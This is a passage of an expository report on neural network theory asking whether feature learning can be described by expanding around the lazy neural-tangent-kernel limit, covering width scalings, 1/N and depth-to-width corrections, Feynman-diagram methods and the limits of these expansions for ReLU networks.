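# Can feature learning in neural networks be reached by expanding around the lazy kernel limit?

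## The lazy limit, feature learning and what makes an approximation controlled

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The input passes through one or more hidden layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The width N is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. The values of the hidden neurons for a given input are the network's features, its internal representation of that input.

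Theorists study very wide networks because an average over many neurons is easier to predict than any single neuron. With one common choice of scaling, as the width N goes to infinity, the network acts as a linear model in its parameters and its features stay fixed at their random initial values. This is the lazy limit, and it can be solved exactly. Networks used in practice do change their features during training, and many researchers think this is crucial to their success. When a problem is close to one that has been solved, physicists often start from the known solution and add small corrections, a procedure they call perturbative expansion. The question here is whether such corrections to the lazy limit can describe networks that learn features, or whether a theory of feature learning has to start from something other than the lazy limit.

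### A two-layer network and its tangent kernel

A network with a single hidden layer of N neurons is enough to show the main effects. Theorists call it a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. For an input vector x its output is

f(x) = s · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Here wᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its output weight, φ is the nonlinear function and s is the fixed output scale. The weights start as independent random draws with mean zero and size of order one. How s depends on N determines whether the features change during training.

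Training uses pairs of inputs xⱼ and labels yⱼ. Write Δⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ) for the error on example j, and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps: every parameter θₚ moves downhill on the loss at a speed equal to the slope. For the squared loss this means

dθₚ/dt = Σⱼ Δⱼ ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₚ.

The output at any input x changes only because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives df(x)/dt = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · dθₚ/dt. Substituting the first equation into the second yields

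df(x)/dt = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) Δⱼ, where K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ.

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs. Here, K(x, xⱼ) measures how strongly a step that reduces the error at xⱼ also shifts the output at x.

The equation is exact for any differentiable network of any width and depth, but it is hard to use directly. The kernel is a sum over all the parameters, depends on the random initial weights, and changes as the weights change. Predicting the output therefore requires knowing the whole path of the weights, which was the original problem.

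### Why the kernel freezes under 1/√N scaling

Jacot and colleagues use the output scale s = 1/√N. A sum of N terms with random signs has a typical size of √N, so this choice keeps the output at order one when training starts. Taking the derivatives with respect to aᵢ and wᵢ gives the kernel of the two-layer network:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ ( φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′ ).

Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that this is an average of N independent copies of the same random quantity. It therefore approaches a fixed expected value as N grows, by the law of large numbers, and two very wide networks with different random weights start with practically the same kernel.

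That settles the start of training but not the rest of it. For the later times, consider how fast a single output weight moves. Its speed is

daᵢ/dt = (1/√N) Σⱼ Δⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ),

which is of order 1/√N, and the same holds for the input weights wᵢ. Over a training time that does not grow with N, each neuron moves by about 1/√N, and each term in the kernel changes by no more than that order. The kernel itself moves even less. The changes in its terms carry the random signs of the output weights and mostly cancel in the average, so that the relative change of the kernel is of order 1/N.

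The output can still change enough to fit the labels. It is a sum of N contributions multiplied by a prefactor of 1/√N. Each contribution changes by about 1/√N in a coordinated direction, so the total change is of order N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. Jacot and colleagues observe the same effect in deep networks, where the change in each hidden activation shrinks with width but the collective change stays large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

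Their two main theorems make this sketch precise for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The kernel converges to a deterministic limit at the start and stays there throughout a fixed training time, provided that φ is smooth enough and the total size of the error signal over that time stays bounded. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, φ and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the labels. A network in this limit therefore measures similarity between inputs the same way whether it is trained to recognize cats or to read handwriting.

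When K is constant, the equation for the output is linear and has a closed-form solution. The error component along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix on the training inputs decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. At the end of training, the network's prediction, averaged over random initializations, matches that of kernel regression, a classical method in which the user normally picks the kernel by hand.

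### Laziness at any width

Large width is one way to reach this behavior, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that it is not essential. They multiply the output of any smooth model by a number α and divide the loss by α², which keeps the speed of learning comparable. If α is large, a tiny change in the unscaled output is enough to fit the labels, so the parameters hardly have to move. Over such a short distance, the model is nearly the same as its linearization, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their starting values. They call training lazy when the true and linearized paths stay close until the end.

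Their general theorem assumes that the initial output is zero and the training time is fixed. The parameters then move by at most order 1/α, and the output differs from that of the linearized model by at most order 1/α. The theorem requires no assumption about width. In general, the constants can grow exponentially with the training time, but for the squared loss there is a bound that grows only with the square of the number of training steps.

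For the squared loss they also give a criterion for laziness:

κ = (distance from the initial output to the labels) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)².

Slope and curvature here mean the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A small κ guarantees lazy training, though training can also be lazy when κ is large. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so κ falls as 1/α. For the two-layer network above, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times

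1/√N + 1/(N·s).

With s = 1/√N, both terms equal 1/√N, so a wide enough network must be lazy. With s = 1/N, the second term equals one at every width, so laziness is no longer guaranteed.

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether networks that perform well are lazy. They trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy in normal training and 61.7% when a very large α forced it to be lazy. A widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps somewhat overstate the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training images (61.0% and 55.0% training accuracy), which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. The experiment still shows that the successful versions of these networks were far from the lazy regime.

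Results for other networks are more mixed. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) compared lazy training with feature learning on several image sets, using 10,000 training examples. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better when it learned features. Feature learning can therefore happen without improving performance, and a theory of it has to cover cases where it helps and where it doesn't.

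### How far one neuron moves

The borderline case s = 1/N is mean-field scaling. It is convenient to include an adjustable number γ0, the richness, and write

f(x) = (1/(γ0 N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

Because the output is now smaller, its gradients are smaller too, and training at the old learning rate would stall as N grows. The matching learning rate is γ0²N. With it, the speed of one output weight is

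daᵢ/dt = γ0²N · (1/(γ0 N)) Σⱼ Δⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ) = γ0 Σⱼ Δⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ).

Each neuron moves by an amount of order γ0 regardless of the width N, while the output still changes at a speed of order one. Setting γ0 = 1/√N in these formulas recovers the 1/√N scaling with a learning rate of one, so both scalings belong to the same family.

| | 1/√N scaling | 1/N scaling with fixed γ0 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√N | 1/(γ0 N) |
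| Learning rate | order 1 | γ0²N |
| Output at the start | order 1 | order 1/(γ0√N) |
| Movement of one neuron | order 1/√N | order γ0 |
| Kernel as N → ∞ | constant | changes during training |

At a width of 10,000, ignoring factors of order one, a neuron's weights change by about 0.01 under 1/√N scaling and by about 1 under 1/N scaling with γ0 = 1. The starting weights are also of order one, so in the second case the neuron can end up pointing in a quite different direction from where it started.

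Deep networks follow the same rule, although under 1/√N scaling a single weight between two hidden layers moves by only about 1/N (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*). Each neuron in the next layer receives input through N such weights, which together shift its preactivation (the weighted sum before the nonlinear function) by about 1/√N. Multiplying the output by α changes this shift to about 1/(α√N), which is of order one when α = 1/√N. The quantity 1/(α√N) is the richness γ0 in another notation. Halverson derives the same scaling from three requirements: preactivations of order one at the start, predictions that move at a finite speed, and preactivations that move at a finite speed. The last requirement fixes the extra factor of 1/√N in the output. The extension of this scheme to deep networks is called maximal-update parametrization (µP).

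### What counts as feature learning

The kernel stays fixed in the lazy limit, so the natural measure of feature learning is how far the kernel moves during training. Geiger and colleagues use the relative change ‖K(end) − K(start)‖ / ‖K(start)‖, computed on test inputs. In this report, a network learns features if this change does not vanish in the limit being considered. The same test can be applied to the kernel of each hidden layer, which is the average of φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′)) over the layer's neurons, where h is the preactivation.

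Geiger and colleagues measured the relative change in the kernel for networks of different widths while varying α over eleven orders of magnitude. The curves for different widths differed when plotted against α alone but coincided when plotted against α√N. The kernel's change became as large as the kernel itself when α was of order 1/√N, that is, when γ0 was of order one. Kernel regression with the kernel taken from the end of training generalized essentially as well as the trained network, so for those networks the final kernel contained nearly all of what training had added to the features.

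Halverson's definition is instead based on whether preactivations move by an amount of order one, while Chizat and colleagues measure the share of neurons that respond to the same inputs before and after training. These measures usually agree on whether a network is lazy, but none shows that the movement was useful, because a kernel can change a lot without becoming better suited to the task.

### Two dials and two expansions

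Width N and richness γ0 can be set independently, and much confusion comes from changing both at once. If we hold γ0 fixed as N grows, the features still change during training. Under 1/√N scaling, however, γ0 equals 1/√N, so widening the network also makes it lazier, and infinite width itself appears to prevent feature learning.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, tested this on convolutional networks that had to tell boats from planes. Networks with 250 and 500 channels per layer (the convolutional counterpart of width) followed nearly the same curves of loss and kernel change when γ0 was the same, and networks with a larger γ0 changed their kernels more and trained faster. A simpler case from the same work has an exact formula. Take an infinitely wide two-layer network in which φ is the identity, and inputs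 that are orthogonal and of unit length in suitable units. During training the hidden-layer kernel grows only in the direction of the labels, from 1 to

√(1 + γ0²Y²),

where Y is the length of the vector of labels. At γ0 = 0 nothing moves. At γ0Y = 1 the kernel has grown by 41% in that direction, with N infinite throughout.

Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the passage from lazy to rich can be gradual, as in this formula, or sharp, depending on the model.

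With two dials there are two expansions. The expansion in 1/N keeps the scaling fixed and corrects for the finite number of neurons. The expansion in γ0 stays at infinite width and corrects for the movement of the features. In the second case one writes any quantity q of interest as

q = q₀ + γ0 q₁ + γ0² q₂ + …,

where q₀ is its value in the lazy limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the first-order and third-order corrections to the kernels vanish, so that feature learning first appears at order γ0². The relative change of the NTK at that order is proportional to γ0²L. Under 1/√N scaling this equals L/N, the ratio of depth to width.

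Despite this agreement, the two expansions describe different things. The kernel moves deterministically at infinite width, but at finite width it also fluctuates from one random initialization to the next, so the 1/N series has to describe both the movement and the fluctuations.

The limit around which the 1/N series expands also depends on the scaling. Under 1/√N scaling it is the lazy limit, whereas at fixed γ0 it is a limit in which the features already move. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, compute the leading terms of the series at fixed γ0 (their γ) and describe their results as perturbative in width but "non-perturbative in the strength of feature learning". A claim that feature learning is or is not perturbative is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the expansion parameter and the starting point.

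### Controlled, convergent, asymptotic, non-perturbative

An approximation is *controlled* if its error shrinks at a known rate as some stated parameter goes to zero. For example, the textbook formula for the period of a pendulum ignores the size of the swing. Its relative error is about θ²/16 for a swing of θ radians to each side, or 0.25% at θ = 0.2. Halving the swing divides the error by four. The theorem of Chizat and colleagues is of this type, with 1/α as the small parameter.

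An *uncontrolled* approximation has no such parameter in the situation where it is used. For example, a simple theory of magnets replaces each atom's neighbors with their average. For the standard Ising model on a cubic lattice, where each atom has six neighbors, this overestimates the temperature at which the magnetism disappears by about a third, and nothing in the problem can be made smaller to improve the answer. The same averaging becomes controlled if the number of neighbors can grow without limit.

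A series is *convergent* at a given value of its parameter if its sum approaches a definite number as terms are added. The series 1 − x + x² − x³ + … converges to 1/(1 + x) for x between −1 and 1. At x = 2 the series diverges, although 1/(1 + x) equals 1/3 there. The divergence of a series therefore doesn't imply that the quantity it was meant to describe is infinite or undefined.

An *asymptotic* series need not converge, but its sum to a fixed number of terms becomes accurate as the parameter goes to zero. The integral of e^(−t)/(1 + xt) over all positive t has the series 1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …, whose coefficients grow as factorials, so the series diverges for every positive x. At x = 0.1, the first ten terms give the integral to within 0.0002. After that the terms begin to grow, and including more of them makes the answer worse. Such a series gives controlled approximations for small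 x, but its accuracy at any given x is limited.

A quantity is *non-perturbative* with respect to an expansion if no finite number of terms of that expansion yields it. For example, the function e^(−1/x) is positive for positive x, but it approaches zero so fast as x shrinks that every coefficient of its power series at x = 0 is zero. The same function has a convergent series around x = 1, and a few terms of that series give nearby values to many digits.

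### The question in its two readings

The behavior of e^(−1/x) separates two questions that discussions of feature learning often conflate, namely whether feature learning lies outside the series around the lazy limit and whether it lies outside every controlled approximation. Even if the series misses feature learning, an expansion around a different starting point may capture it with a small parameter of its own. The obvious candidate is the limit of infinite width at fixed γ0, with 1/N as the parameter, which Huang and Deng list beside the lazy limit among the controlled infinite-width limits. How far proofs support that description for deep networks is a separate question. Bordelon and Pehlevan noted in 2022 that their derivation relies on heuristic techniques from physics and assumes that the training time and number of examples stay fixed as the width grows.

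Researchers have taken three positions on the matter:

- The lazy limit is an adequate starting point, and corrections in the ratio of depth to width account for feature learning.
- Feature learning needs a different infinite-width limit, one in which the features move from the outset and the corrections for finite width are small.
- Trained networks of practical interest may have no small parameter at all, in which case neither limit gives a controlled description of them.

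## First position: corrections in depth over width account for feature learning

All trained networks have finite width, so the lazy limit describes none of them exactly. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which draws on joint research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) attribute feature learning to this difference. They accept that an infinitely wide network under 1/√N scaling keeps its random initial features. They still start from that limit because a wide network of finite size differs from it by small corrections that they can calculate, and the first correction already includes changes in the kernel during training.

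The vocabulary comes from particle physics. A free theory describes particles that pass through each other without effect, and physicists can solve it exactly. An interacting theory adds small terms that couple the particles. In the lazy limit, the outputs of randomly initialized networks follow a Gaussian distribution, so all cumulants beyond the covariance vanish. At finite width, small higher cumulants appear, which correspond to the interactions. In *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat width as controlling the strength of these interactions. Adding neurons brings the distribution over functions closer to a Gaussian, and in that sense makes it simpler, even though the network has more parameters.

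The distribution of a trained network's output then becomes a series p₀ + p₁/N + p₂/N² + …, where p₀ is the lazy limit. Roberts and Yaida compute p₁.

### One training step beyond first order

Take a single step of gradient descent with learning rate η. It changes the parameter θₚ by

δθₚ = η Σⱼ Δⱼ ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₚ,

where Δⱼ is again the error on training example j. The output responds to first order through its slope, to second order through its curvature, and so on:

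δf(x) = Σₚ ∂f/∂θₚ δθₚ + ½ Σₚᵣ ∂²f/∂θₚ∂θᵣ δθₚ δθᵣ + ⅙ Σₚᵣₛ ∂³f/∂θₚ∂θᵣ∂θₛ δθₚ δθᵣ δθₛ + …

Substituting the parameter changes turns this into a series in the errors:

δf(x) = η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) Δⱼ + (η²/2) Σⱼₖ D(x; xⱼ, xₖ) Δⱼ Δₖ + (η³/6) Σⱼₖₗ E(x; xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) Δⱼ Δₖ Δₗ + …

Here K is the NTK, and D is a new object:

D(x; x₁, x₂) = Σₚᵣ ∂²f(x)/∂θₚ∂θᵣ · ∂f(x₁)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x₂)/∂θᵣ.

Roberts and Yaida call D the differential of the NTK, or dNTK, because it also determines how the NTK changes in the same step:

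δK(x, x′) = η Σⱼ [ D(x; x′, xⱼ) + D(x′; x, xⱼ) ] Δⱼ + …

In the lazy limit, D is zero and the kernel stays fixed. When D is not zero, the kernel changes, and the direction of the change depends on the task because the errors Δⱼ contain the labels.

D also depends on the parameters, so it changes during training. Two more objects, the ddNTKs, control that change. One is E in the series above, which combines the third derivative of the output with three first derivatives. The other combines two second derivatives with two first derivatives. The ddNTKs determine the change in D, which determines the change in K, which determines the change in the output. The chain stops at the ddNTKs because they keep their initial values at order 1/N. Infinitely small steps remove the η² and η³ terms from any single step, but the kernel still changes over many steps through the same chain.

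### Why these terms are of order 1/N

The two-layer network with an output factor of 1/√N shows where the powers of N come from. Each derivative of f with respect to the weights of one neuron carries a factor of 1/√N, and mixed derivatives between different neurons vanish. D is therefore a sum over N neurons, where each term is a product of three derivatives and has size N^(−3/2). Each term contains an odd power of the output weight aᵢ, so the signs are random and the sum is about √N times as large as a single term. This gives D a size of √N × N^(−3/2) = 1/N.

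The ddNTKs are products of four derivatives, which gives N^(−2) per neuron. The power of aᵢ is now even, so the signs no longer cancel, and the sum over neurons is N × N^(−2) = 1/N. Products of five or six derivatives are of order 1/N². A consistent theory at order 1/N therefore needs only the dNTK and both ddNTKs.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, extended this counting to deep networks. Their rule covers the average, over random initializations, of any product of m factors, where each factor is the output or one of its derivatives. Join two factors whenever they share a parameter index that the expression sums over, so that the factors fall into clusters. The average is then at most of order N^s, with

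s = (number of even-sized clusters) + ½ (number of odd-sized clusters) − m/2.

The NTK has two factors in one cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0. The product of the dNTK with the output has four factors, three in one cluster and the output in a cluster of its own, so s = ½ × 2 − 2 = −1. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the rule in special cases, including deep linear networks, and conjectured it in general. The rule implies that the NTK changes by order 1/N during training but does not give the coefficient.

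Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, supplied proofs for the moving kernel. Under gradient flow the NTK, here K₂, obeys the first of an endless sequence of equations:

dK₂(x₁, x₂)/dt = Σⱼ K₃(x₁, x₂, xⱼ) Δⱼ, dK₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)/dt = Σⱼ K₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, xⱼ) Δⱼ, …

Each new kernel contains one more derivative factor than the one before and is typically smaller in powers of 1/√N. Huang and Yau proved that truncating the sequence approximates the true dynamics well, and that truncating it later improves the approximation. Their theorems assume a smooth activation and a training time that does not grow too fast with width. Under those assumptions, and at fixed depth, the expansion around the lazy limit is a controlled approximation.

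### How depth enters

In a deep network, fluctuations in one layer carry over into the next, which adds its own. Roberts and Yaida track this with recursion relations that give each layer's statistics in terms of the previous layer's. They initialize the weights at *criticality*, the variance at which a typical signal neither grows nor shrinks exponentially with depth.

The recursion is easiest to follow for ReLU, the activation φ(z) = max(z, 0). At layer ℓ, the correlation between the dNTK and the output grows by an amount proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2, and these contributions add up to about ℓ³/6. The NTK collects one contribution of similar size from each layer, so it grows as ℓ. The effect on the network's predictions depends on the dNTK correlation divided by the square of the NTK, which grows as ℓ³/ℓ² = ℓ. The width contributes a factor of 1/N, so the relative size of the effect is ℓ/N.

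At the last layer, their formula gives L/(3N) for a ReLU network without trainable biases and −L/(12N) for tanh. The contributions of the ddNTKs also scale as L/N wherever the expansion applies. The true expansion parameter is therefore r = L/N, and truncating the series after the first correction leaves an error of order r².

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks without assuming that r is small. With weights of variance 2/N, each ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of the incoming signal by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. The product of L such factors still has mean 1, but its mean square is (1 + 5/N)^L, or about e^(5L/N) for large N.

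Hanin and Nica proved that the fluctuations of the NTK also grow exponentially in L/N, as does the average size of the kernel's first update in training. If depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, the kernel therefore stays random and keeps moving. This matters for the first position because it means that infinite width removes feature learning under 1/√N scaling only if the depth stays fixed. The drawback is that the same ratio also makes the kernel unpredictable.

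### What a network learns at this order

In the lazy limit the output is linear in the parameters. Writing uₚ for the distance that parameter p has moved, the change in the output is Σₚ uₚ gₚ(x), where the fixed functions gₚ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂θₚ serve as features. One order further, the features themselves depend on the parameters:

gₚ(x) + Σᵣ ψₚᵣ(x) uᵣ, with ψₚᵣ(x) = ∂²f(x)/∂θₚ∂θᵣ.

This is what Roberts and Yaida mean by representation learning. They call the functions ψₚᵣ meta features because the features evolve as a linear model built on them. There is one feature for every weight, not every neuron, as jylin04 points out in a summary of the book on the forum LessWrong, so inspecting the features individually is hard even in a small network.

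A model with one parameter shows what the change does to predictions. Let f(x) = u g(x) + (ε/2) u² ψ(x), where ε is small, and fit it to a single example x₁ with label y, choosing units in which g(x₁) = 1. To first order in ε, the fitted parameter is u = y − (ε/2) y² ψ(x₁), and the prediction at any other input is

f(x) = y g(x) + (ε/2) y² [ ψ(x) − ψ(x₁) g(x) ].

Doubling the label doubles the first term, which is ordinary kernel regression, but quadruples the second. No fixed kernel can produce the second term's dependence on the label, because kernel regression is always linear in the labels.

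A consistent description of real networks adds a cubic term to this quadratic model, because the ddNTKs are as large as the dNTK. The cubic term lets the meta features change too. In the lazy limit, Roberts and Yaida can reach the trained network in one large step, and any other algorithm that fits the data gives the same predictions. At finite width, the result depends on the training algorithm. The single step now misses the labels by an amount of order 1/N, and a second step has to correct it. Ordinary gradient descent gives slightly different predictions on new inputs from this two-step method. Both solutions have the same form, in which six tensors contain everything that depends on the algorithm.

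Bayesian neural networks show a similar effect without training dynamics. Bayesian inference starts from the prior, the distribution of randomly initialized networks, and reweights it by how well each network fits the data. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian Processes and Neural Networks at Finite Widths*, calculated how the prior departs from a Gaussian at order 1/N and how this affects the inferred outputs.

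The hidden features shift as well, and one training example is enough to see why. Let G be the kernel of the last hidden layer at that input, with prior mean G₀ and a small prior variance v. Given G, the output is Gaussian with variance G, so networks with a large G fit a large label better. Reweighting the prior moves the mean of G, to first order in v, to

G₀ + (v/2G₀) (y²/G₀ − 1).

The kernel grows if the squared label is larger than its expected value under the prior and shrinks if it is smaller. This shift is of order 1/N at fixed depth because v is. Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues derived the corresponding correction for whole training sets in *Asymptotics of Representation Learning in Finite Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) and found that it has largely the same form across architectures. In deep linear networks with layers of equal width, the correction to the kernel of layer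 ℓ is proportional to ℓ/N. The role of the depth-to-width ratio therefore does not depend on the details of gradient descent, since the ratio already governs how much the kernel varies in the prior.

### Does the lazy limit already contain features?

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) question the premise that the lazy limit lacks feature learning. They agree that the change in each hidden neuron vanishes as the network gets wider, but the combined size of these changes does not. In their experiments on wide ReLU networks, the last hidden layer moved significantly. They also prove that its activations do not stay constant with probability one, and conclude that a strict division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple.

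The scaling in the previous section confirms the observation about combined size. At a width of 10,000, each neuron in the last hidden layer changes by about 0.01, ignoring factors of order one. The vector of all 10,000 changes then has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and this length is the same at any width. But the activation vector has a length of about 100, so it moves by 1% of its length, and this fraction shrinks as 1/√N.

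The kernel of the hidden layer changes even less, by about 1/N, or 0.0001 at this width, because the changes in individual neurons mostly cancel when averaged. The output still responds fully, through the collective effect that Jacot and colleagues had described.

The redefinition is therefore consistent, but under it every lazy network learns features, even though its predictions remain those of a fixed kernel. Roberts and Yaida are looking for a kernel that adapts to the labels, and the redefinition does not provide one. By the measure used in this report, the lazy limit has no feature learning.

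### The best ratio of depth to width

Roberts and Yaida argue that making a network deeper and narrower does not improve it without limit, because increasing L/N increases the differences between random initializations as well as feature learning. They distinguish three regimes. As L/N approaches zero, the network is effectively lazy. When L/N is small but not zero, the neurons interact weakly, and the first correction describes the trained network well. When L/N is much larger than one, the differences between initializations are so large that no simple description applies, and the network behaves chaotically.

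The best ratio of depth to width, r*, is large enough to allow feature learning but small enough to limit noise. As a simple illustration, suppose the benefit of feature learning is br and the harm from fluctuations is cr², for some constants b and c. The net benefit br − cr² is largest at r* = b/(2c). Roberts and Yaida instead estimate r* using information theory, and they report that it falls within the range where the expansion works. They also find that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, increase r* and so allow deeper networks.

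They treat r* as the upper boundary of the region where their theory is effective, so the best network sits at the edge of that region. In the sketch, the second-order term at r* is not a small correction, since it is half as large as the first-order term.

Two ReLU networks without biases illustrate the range:

| | Shallow and wide | Deep and narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Depth L | 3 | 50 |
| Width N | 1,000 | 100 |
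| Ratio L/N | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Normalized dNTK, L/(3N) | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Order of the neglected terms, (L/N)² | 0.000009 | 0.25 |
| Spread of the squared signal length between initializations | 12% of the mean | 320% of the mean |

The last row is the square root of (1 + 5/N)^L − 1. The theory is very accurate for the shallow network, but the kernel there moves little. For the deep network, the neglected terms are half as large as the ratio, and two random initializations can differ by several times the mean. The spread across initializations is also much larger than the dNTK effect in both columns. It grows as √(L/N) when the ratio is small, whereas the dNTK effect grows as L/N. Predictions at this order are therefore most useful for averages over many networks.

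A commenter on jylin04's post objected that the expansion is accurate near the lazy limit, so a network becomes predictable only to the extent that its ability to learn features has been crippled. The commenter also argued that large models use scalings that keep them away from the lazy limit, so the series would need too many terms to be useful for them.

Roberts and Yaida replied that many successful networks, from simple ones to the language model GPT-3, have depth-to-width ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives a ratio of 0.008. At such ratios the neglected terms would be of order 0.0001 to 0.01. They added that 1/√N scaling is close to common practice and preserves feature learning if depth grows in proportion to width. Yaida later found a family of scalings that preserve feature learning, of which µP is the member that needs no growth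 in depth. Roberts and Yaida also conceded that µP lies in a strongly coupled regime where many of the book's tools do not work.

Their reply addresses the concern about truncation better than the concern about feature learning. A ratio of 0.008 makes the neglected terms small, but it also makes the leading change in the kernel small unless a large coefficient multiplies it. That coefficient depends on the data, the labels and the length of training. If it is large, the coefficients of the next terms may be large too, and we can no longer judge the accuracy of the series from L/N alone. The argument from practical aspect ratios is therefore incomplete without measurements of how far the kernels of trained networks move. A separate question is whether a corrected kernel can learn tasks that the fixed kernel cannot.

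### Computing the corrections with diagrams

Roberts and Yaida chose not to print their experimental checks, and their recursions are long enough to discourage others from using them. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, address both problems. A Feynman diagram is a drawing that fixed rules translate into one term of a calculation. Dyer and Gur-Ari used diagrams to find powers of N, and the new rules also give the coefficients.

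The rules build the statistics of one layer from those of the layer below:

- Solid lines represent preactivations, and pairs of dotted lines represent the deviation of the NTK from its mean.
- Two external lines meet at a vertex and continue as one internal line, which belongs to a single neuron of the layer below. Each vertex contributes a factor of 1/N.
- A white blob represents a Gaussian average over all the internal lines attached to it, which must all belong to the same neuron.
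- A vertex with four internal lines represents a correlation that already exists in the layer below, and it brings its own factor of 1/N.

To find a cumulant, one draws every diagram with the right external lines and power of N, sums over the neurons, and adds the results.

One part of the joint cumulant of two preactivations and the NTK pairs each preactivation with one side of the NTK. Each pair meets at a vertex, and the two vertices together contribute 1/N². If both internal lines belong to the same neuron, there are N choices of neuron, so the total is N × 1/N² = 1/N. If they belong to different neurons, there are about N² choices, but the neurons are connected only through a correlation from the layer below, which contributes another factor of 1/N. The total is then N² × 1/N² × 1/N = 1/N. All other diagrams are forbidden or of higher order, so these two give the entire recursion at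 this order.

Guillen and colleagues prove that their rules reproduce the known recursions at order 1/N, including those for the dNTK and ddNTKs. They also use five diagrams to derive the first correction to the mean of the NTK, a result they believe is new. They show that critical initialization, which stabilizes signals in the lazy limit, also stabilizes every cumulant involving the NTK, to all orders in 1/N. For ReLU and similar activations, they find that the mean of K(x, x), the kernel of an input with itself, has no finite-width correction. This is consistent with Hanin and Nica's findings, because the spread of a random quantity can grow exponentially while its mean stays the same.

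They tested the corrections numerically on fully connected networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Solving the recursions requires averages over up to four Gaussian variables, which they reduced to lower-dimensional integrals wherever possible. They then compared the fourth-layer kernels for two different inputs with averages over random networks, using 100,000 networks for the NTK and a million for the preactivation covariance. At widths above about 20, the corrected kernels agreed closely with the sampled ones, while the infinite-width kernels differed visibly. The ratio of depth to width is 0.2 at the fourth layer with a width of 20, so one correction term is enough even when the ratio is not especially small.

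Further experiments supported the other predictions. In ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, the average NTK grew linearly with depth at the critical weight variance of 2, and exponentially or otherwise nonlinearly at other values. In four-layer ReLU networks, averages over five million initializations showed no correction to K(x, x), while the kernel between different inputs approached its infinite-width value only as the width grew.

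All of these comparisons concern networks before training. They confirm that the expansion gives the right statistics at initialization, with surprising accuracy for narrow networks. The first position also depends on the expansion predicting how the kernel changes over a full training run, which these comparisons do not test.

### The conditions on validity

The expansion requires a small ratio L/N and an initialization at or near criticality. Away from criticality, signals and gradients grow or shrink exponentially with depth, and the scaling with L/N no longer holds. Roberts and Yaida derive their results for fully connected networks but expect the method to carry over to any architecture with a suitable infinite-width limit. Guillen and colleagues also study only fully connected networks. They see no conceptual obstacle to other types, but these would need modified rules, and a full analysis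 beyond order 1/N has not yet been done.

The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU from the theory of training even though its initial statistics are among the easiest to compute. Roberts and Yaida illustrate the problem with a single neuron whose output is max(x + b, 0), where b is an adjustable bias. Suppose that x + b is 0.1 and a training step lowers b by 0.3. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the slope at the starting point, which is 1, and predicts a new output of −0.2. The actual output is 0, because the neuron has switched off. Higher-order terms do not correct the error, because all higher derivatives at the starting point are zero.

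In a wide network, some neurons cross this threshold at every step. Roberts and Yaida measured how much the NTK changes in deep ReLU networks and found that the change shrinks with width roughly as 1/√N, much more slowly than the 1/N given by their expansion. They conclude that their method cannot describe feature learning in ReLU networks quantitatively, and that doing so will probably require an entirely new approach. They expect the expansion to hold for smooth substitutes such as GELU.

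## Second position: feature learning needs a different infinite-width limit

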